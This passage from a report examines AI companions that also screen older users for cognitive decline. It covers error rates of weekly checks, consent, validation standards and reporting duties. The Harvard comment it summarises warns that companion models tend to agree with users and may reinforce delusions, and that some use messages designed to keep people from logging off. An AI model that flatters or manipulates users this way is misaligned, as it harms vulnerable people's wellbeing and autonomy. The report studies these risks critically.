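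Comparing a person's results with her own earlier ones works only if the software stays the same. If the maker installs a more accurate speech recogniser, her transcripts will contain fewer errors, which may hide a real decline. If the new version also leaves less time to answer, a healthy person's replies will get shorter and look like decline. Smaller changes have had large effects. Different sound processing hurt the Parkinson's classifier, and a different counting method hurt delayed-recall scoring in the Cantonese study.

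The harm from a mistaken assessment depends largely on who is told about it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) makes this point about detecting unhealthy dependence on AI companions, where a prompt inside the app has different consequences from telling a third party. It also warns against treating disclosure or attachment to an AI as evidence of dysfunction, an easy mistake for software that assesses lonely people. Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in dementia care*, warn that families, clinicians, insurers and commercial platforms may share such data without transparent oversight.

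A maker can't promise that only the family will learn of a system's warning about a user's decline. In 2022, according to Simon and colleagues, fourteen US states required "any person" who learned that an older person was suffering neglect to report it. A company whose data suggested that a user was impaired and without adequate care might therefore have to tell the state, and that could lead to guardianship. A person under guardianship can lose the right to vote, manage property or choose where to live, and winning those rights back is expensive even if the data were wrong.

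Even accurate information can mislead the person who receives it. Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, sent a son daily AI-written summaries of his mother's life for three months, using data from her watch and home sensors. One summary might describe her as "mostly sedentary" and list her movements around the kitchen. Each statement matched the sensor data, but she thought that together they made her look housebound, when she had been out walking her dog. She also worried that her heart-rate readings would alarm her son, who wasn't concerned about them. The study covered only one family, so it can't show how common such worries are, and it didn't assess cognition. But sensors and transcripts record some parts of a life better than others, and a companion's report on someone's memory would have the same problem.

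### What happens when the software judges every week

A companion might check its users' cognition once a week and correctly clear 98% of healthy people each time, a rate that few of the tools in earlier sections reach. If its errors fall at random, about 65% of healthy users will still get at least one false flag in a year (1 − 0.98^52), the same share as in the earlier example of twice-weekly calls with a 1% error rate.

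Real errors tend to fall on the same people, though. Suppose that 90% of healthy users have a 0.5% chance of a false flag each week and the remaining 10% have a 15.5% chance. The average is still 2%, and 1,000 healthy users still get a total of about 1,040 false flags a year. But only 31% of users now get at least one during the year, and those in the higher-risk 10% get about eight each.

One remedy is to act only after flags in two consecutive weeks. The table compares this rule with acting on a single flag. The last column assumes that 10% of users are impaired and that the software catches all of them within the year, which is generous.

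| Rule for acting | Pattern of errors | Healthy users wrongly flagged in a year | Flagged people who are impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | Random | 65% | 15% |
| One flag | Concentrated on a tenth of users | 31% | 27% |
| Two weeks in a row | Random | 2% | 85% |
| Two weeks in a row | Concentrated on a tenth of users | 7% | 62% |

Waiting for a second flag nearly eliminates random errors. It helps the unlucky tenth much less because the same software tends to repeat the same mistake, and two thirds of them would still be flagged twice in a row at some point in the year. A different test given by a person is a better check if it doesn't share the software's weakness. Going by the Yorkshire study, a healthy bilingual user whom the software misjudged could easily fail the MoCA too, and RUDAS would be a fairer second test.

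Requiring two flags in a row also delays true warnings, but the delay is short for a condition that develops over years. If the software catches an impaired person 60% of the time each week, the average wait is under two weeks for one flag and a little over four for two in a row. At 30%, which may be more realistic for MCI, the average waits are about three weeks and 14 weeks. These averages assume that the software has the same independent chance of catching the person each week. Someone whose impairment doesn't show in conversation might never be flagged.

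EMJ's *Remote Cognitive Testing Tracks Alzheimer's Decline* describes a 2026 smartphone study in which frequent remote tests detected subtle change faster than conventional methods. The participants took memory tests rather than chatting, but the study still suggests that a companion would do better to estimate a trend over months than to issue a verdict every week.

### Proposals from industry, academics and care providers

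The only proposal with numerical thresholds comes from the Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease, a group of business leaders from the pharmaceutical, diagnostics, finance and other industries. Its work group, which also included academics, clinicians and patient advocates, published *Acceptable standards for clinic-based digital cognitive assessments* in December 2025. According to the group's press release (Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease (2026)), a test used to detect impairment should have at least 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity. A test that supports a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment (MCI), or that distinguishes MCI due to Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition, should have at least 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

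These thresholds are hard to meet. BioCog, the Swedish tablet test, had a specificity of 82% in primary care, just below the lowest threshold of 85%. Yet 85% is far too low for a companion. With weekly checks and random errors, a tool with that specificity would wrongly flag nearly every healthy user within a year. The work group wrote its thresholds for single tests in a clinic, and its follow-up, set out in *Clinical implementation of digital cognitive assessments* (Tariot, Gitelman and Govia, 2026), is also about supervised tests.

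Julian De Freitas, the Harvard Business School researcher who studied chatbots and loneliness, discussed AI companions for dementia in a 2025 comment in *Nature Mental Health*. *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises it. De Freitas counts monitoring among the possible benefits, since a companion could record agitation or shifts in language. He also warns that language models tend to agree with users, which could reinforce delusions, and that some companions use messages designed to stop people logging off. He wants regulators to require trials of the products on sale and to examine marketing that blurs wellbeing support and medical treatment. The trial requirement would affect companies that, like NewDays, cite trials of something other than the product they sell.

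Berlinger and colleagues analyse the code of ethics that Intuition Robotics wrote for ElliQ. Two of the seven co-authors, including the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, disclose in the paper that they work for the company. The paper distinguishes companions from surveillance devices and concludes that any health monitoring needs the user's own permission. While developing ElliQ, the team discussed whether a relative who had paid for the device should have a claim on what it records, and decided that the user should control the data. If a relative suggests a goal, such as more exercise, ElliQ must get the user's agreement before promoting it.

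These are good commitments, but the paper interprets the company's documents and doesn't test whether the device keeps these commitments. The code also promises that users will always truly understand what they are consenting to, which nobody can guarantee for a person with dementia. ElliQ is also supposed to remind users that it is a robot, especially if it detects confusion. So even a company that rejects surveillance has given its companion a small role as examiner, and the paper gives no figures on how well ElliQ detects confusion.

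LeadingAge, an American association of organisations that care for older people, advises its members that AI companions are valuable because they can build trust, and need careful oversight for the same reason. It recommends starting with a small group, asking who has access to the conversations, considering each person's cognitive status and being willing to stop. It says companions may reveal patterns in mood or daily rhythm, but doesn't suggest asking vendors how accurate those patterns are.

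### What seven standards would cost

All of these proposals are voluntary, and none covers every issue the role conflict raises. The table lists seven standards for dual-role systems and the origin of each. Those marked "Inference" go beyond the recommendations in the named sources.

| Standard | Origin | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Validation in the population served | Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer’s Disease, for clinic tests; Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues, for dementia AI generally | A long study with repeated examinations |
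| Results for each subgroup | Inference; the Initiative asks for diverse samples | Recruiting enough people from every group |
| Separate consent for assessment | Simon and colleagues; Berlinger and colleagues | Fewer people assessed |
| Telling users who sees results | Berlinger and colleagues; LeadingAge raises the question with providers | Some users say less, or leave |
| Human confirmation before action | Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues ask for a route to a professional; a strict rule is an inference | Staff time |
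| Revalidation after updates | Inference from the call by Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues to monitor drift | Running two versions at once |
| Company without assessment | Inference from the objection of Simon and colleagues to bundled features | Lost sales to buyers who want monitoring |

Validating a monitor takes longer than validating a test, because researchers have to wait for some users to decline. If 3% of users became impaired each year, a one-year study of 1,000 people would yield 30 cases. A companion that caught 24 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 80%, which is compatible with a true value from 63% to 90%. Researchers would also have to examine everyone at the start and the end. A start-up may not be able to afford such a study, but a service as large as CareCall could recruit enough people.

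Simon and colleagues doubt that regulators could enforce such demands. Agencies like the FDA may lack the staff and legal authority, and their rules assume that products change more slowly than software does. Simon and colleagues would rather build safeguards into the design, such as a visible sign that monitoring is on. These safeguards protect users' choices, but they can't show whether the system is right when it flags cognitive decline.

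Without subgroup results, a tool could meet the Initiative's 85% specificity threshold on average but miss it for one group, as the CognoMemory classifiers would for multilingual speakers. However, if makers must publish subgroup results, one with a poor result may exclude that group from the tool's intended use. This would leave the group without a tool, which is arguably better than having one that is wrong a third of the time.

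Disclosing who will see the results may change what users say, and the list of recipients can't be complete if a court or a state agency might obtain the data later. The study of the mother and son suggests also letting users see a report and add to it before it goes out. Some users would then delete a warning that their family needed, and others wouldn't want to see it.

Human confirmation takes a lot of work if the software flags too many people. If a service with 30,000 healthy users acted on every flag in the example above, it would have to examine about 9,000 to 20,000 people a year. Requiring two flags in a row would reduce that to between 600 and 2,000. Someone would still have to examine them, and Simon and colleagues note that geriatric care in the US is already overstretched. Clinicians may also object, since Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues report worries about liability and about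 who is responsible for acting on an automated alert.

After an update, a maker could run the old and new versions side by side for some weeks to work out how their scores correspond. Rescoring old recordings with the new version would be quicker, but the maker would have to keep months of intimate audio. *From Reliance to Overreliance* advises researchers to retain as little of such conversations as they can, and the same reasoning applies to companies. A start-up that rents its language model may not control when the old version disappears. A badly designed rule could also encourage makers to keep an outdated model, leaving users with a worse companion. Makers could freeze only the part that does the scoring, but they would still need to do some checking because a new conversational style would change how people answer.

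Under a right to company without assessment, Janice could have the conversation and the music without the speech report. Companionship may be worth having without any measurement. Joe Verghese, a neurologist at Stony Brook University, said in the article The Star carried that he doubts companions improve cognition, but that lifting patients' mood is "an important outcome in itself". Buyers may disagree, because families often want reassurance and public payers, such as Washington State's Medicaid programme, which began covering ElliQ in 2026, may want measurable results.

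The right also has a limit, because a companion that ignored obvious confusion would be dangerous, as the Meta case showed. A sensible boundary would let the companion respond to confusion, for example by repeating that it is a machine or suggesting a call to a friend, without adding the episode to a chart or sending it to anyone.

### Consent that has to last

Valid consent to monitoring for cognitive decline has to come before the decline, but the decline may already have begun by the time a family buys a monitor. Simon and colleagues call this something of a paradox. Someone like Janice would probably click through a long agreement once. The company could later change what it collects by notifying her of new terms, when she might no longer be able to judge them. Simon and colleagues propose that devices regularly ask users whether to turn monitoring off and remind them how the data might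 be used.

Reminders only help people who understand them. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of generative AI for people with cognitive impairment, found that disclosure didn't guarantee that people understood. Giving a caregiver the controls could reduce the person's say over their own information.

Asking early has its own difficulties. Huang and Simão (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, found that healthy older adults worried that accepting AI agents into their homes might make them more likely to develop dementia. Yet they wanted immediate access to agents that already knew them well if their thinking did decline. A companion introduced only after the decline could not already know them, and it would have no earlier speech for comparison.

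One answer is to decide about monitoring in advance. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* describes a tool that people with dementia and their families can use on their own to choose whether and how they want monitoring. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (2025) cites research in which older adults wanted to keep control for as long as possible and share more if their health declined. A user could therefore agree in advance to share more with her daughter once she is impaired. A clinician should examine her and decide when that point has come, because if the companion decides, a false flag would also take away her privacy.

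People also change their minds. The mother in the summary study said beforehand that she was willing to share anything with her son, but she later felt uneasy. In a design session for Welzijn.AI, the two participants who stood in for family carers disagreed about the value of regular requests for consent. Under a cautious rule, consent would lapse unless the user renewed it, and a refusal would take effect at once, even from someone too impaired to give valid consent.

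The objection to letting people switch off the monitoring is that dementia can make them suspicious or uncooperative. One clinician told Hu and colleagues that some patients find memory questions humiliating, and that people with severe impairment often refuse them. Such a person might switch off the monitoring just when it was most useful. The loss would be limited, because her relatives could still take her to a doctor and the companion would still talk to her.

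A user's consent doesn't cover other people whose speech the system records. A companion that analyses speech depends on audio recording, which experts surveyed for *Domain Experts on Dementia-Care Technologies* rated as the technology most likely to cause family conflict. The companion may also analyse the wrong person's speech. In a variation on Janice's case, Simon and colleagues imagine a roommate whose declining speech sets off alerts about Janice and blocks her bank transfers.

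### The case for fewer rules

A woman who lives alone may have nobody to notice that she has told the same story three times this week. Simon and colleagues, who set out most of the dangers above, also describe patients hiding their difficulties out of embarrassment or fear of losing their independence, and relatives hesitating to raise the subject. Monitoring that spots unsafe card payments or a stove left on could let someone keep shopping online and living at home for longer. *Predicting Working Memory in Healthy Older Adults Using Real-Life Language* suggests that automatic alerts could shorten delays caused by fear of a diagnosis. One of the Dutch experts hoped that Welzijn.AI would reach people who avoid care altogether.

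The high rate of missed diagnosis supports this argument. Hu and colleagues cite estimates that 75% of people with dementia worldwide have no diagnosis, rising to 90% in low- and middle-income countries. Older studies put the share at 93% in China and about 96% in Thailand. Few of these people will see a specialist soon, but many already own a phone.

Each safeguard would leave some companion users unassessed. When seven Indiana clinics offered patients a digital test, two thirds refused. If companion users refused separate consent at the same rate, two thirds would go unassessed, and those with the most to hide might be the most likely to refuse. If a validation study takes two years, existing users who decline during that time would go unnoticed. Many isolated people would get no check at all without this imperfect one.

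This is a serious argument, but it assumes that flags lead to help. In the IU-CHOICE trial, two thirds of the people who screened positive refused further assessment, although they had agreed to the screening. People who never knew they were being assessed are unlikely to be more willing to follow up. The argument also assumes that companions would find the people who need help. Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues (2025), in *Dementia Through Different Eyes*, asked language models and people without medical training to judge from transcripts whether a speaker had dementia, and both tended to miss it. Newer models may do better, but a companion that misses decline could falsely reassure a family.

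Covert assessment could also deprive isolated people of company. If users learn that the friendly caller has been reporting on their cognition, some may stop answering, and then nobody would notice falls or missed meals either. Nobody seems to have measured how many would stop answering.

Strict rules and early detection conflict less if the rules depend on who acts on a flag, which follows from the point about errors in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. A companion could suggest a memory check to its user alone on fairly modest evidence, since a false alarm would cause her some worry and lead to an appointment. Messages to a relative would need her separate consent and a confirmed flag, and reports to an official or an insurer would need every safeguard in the table. An isolated person would then get the suggestion without delay.

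A suggestion alone doesn't help someone too impaired to remember it or act on it. Another person needs to receive the warning, and people who live alone often have no obvious candidate. Asking each user to name a contact at sign-up and confirm the name every few months would take little effort. If a user has nobody to name, a local official could take the role, as South Korean officials already do for missed CareCall calls.
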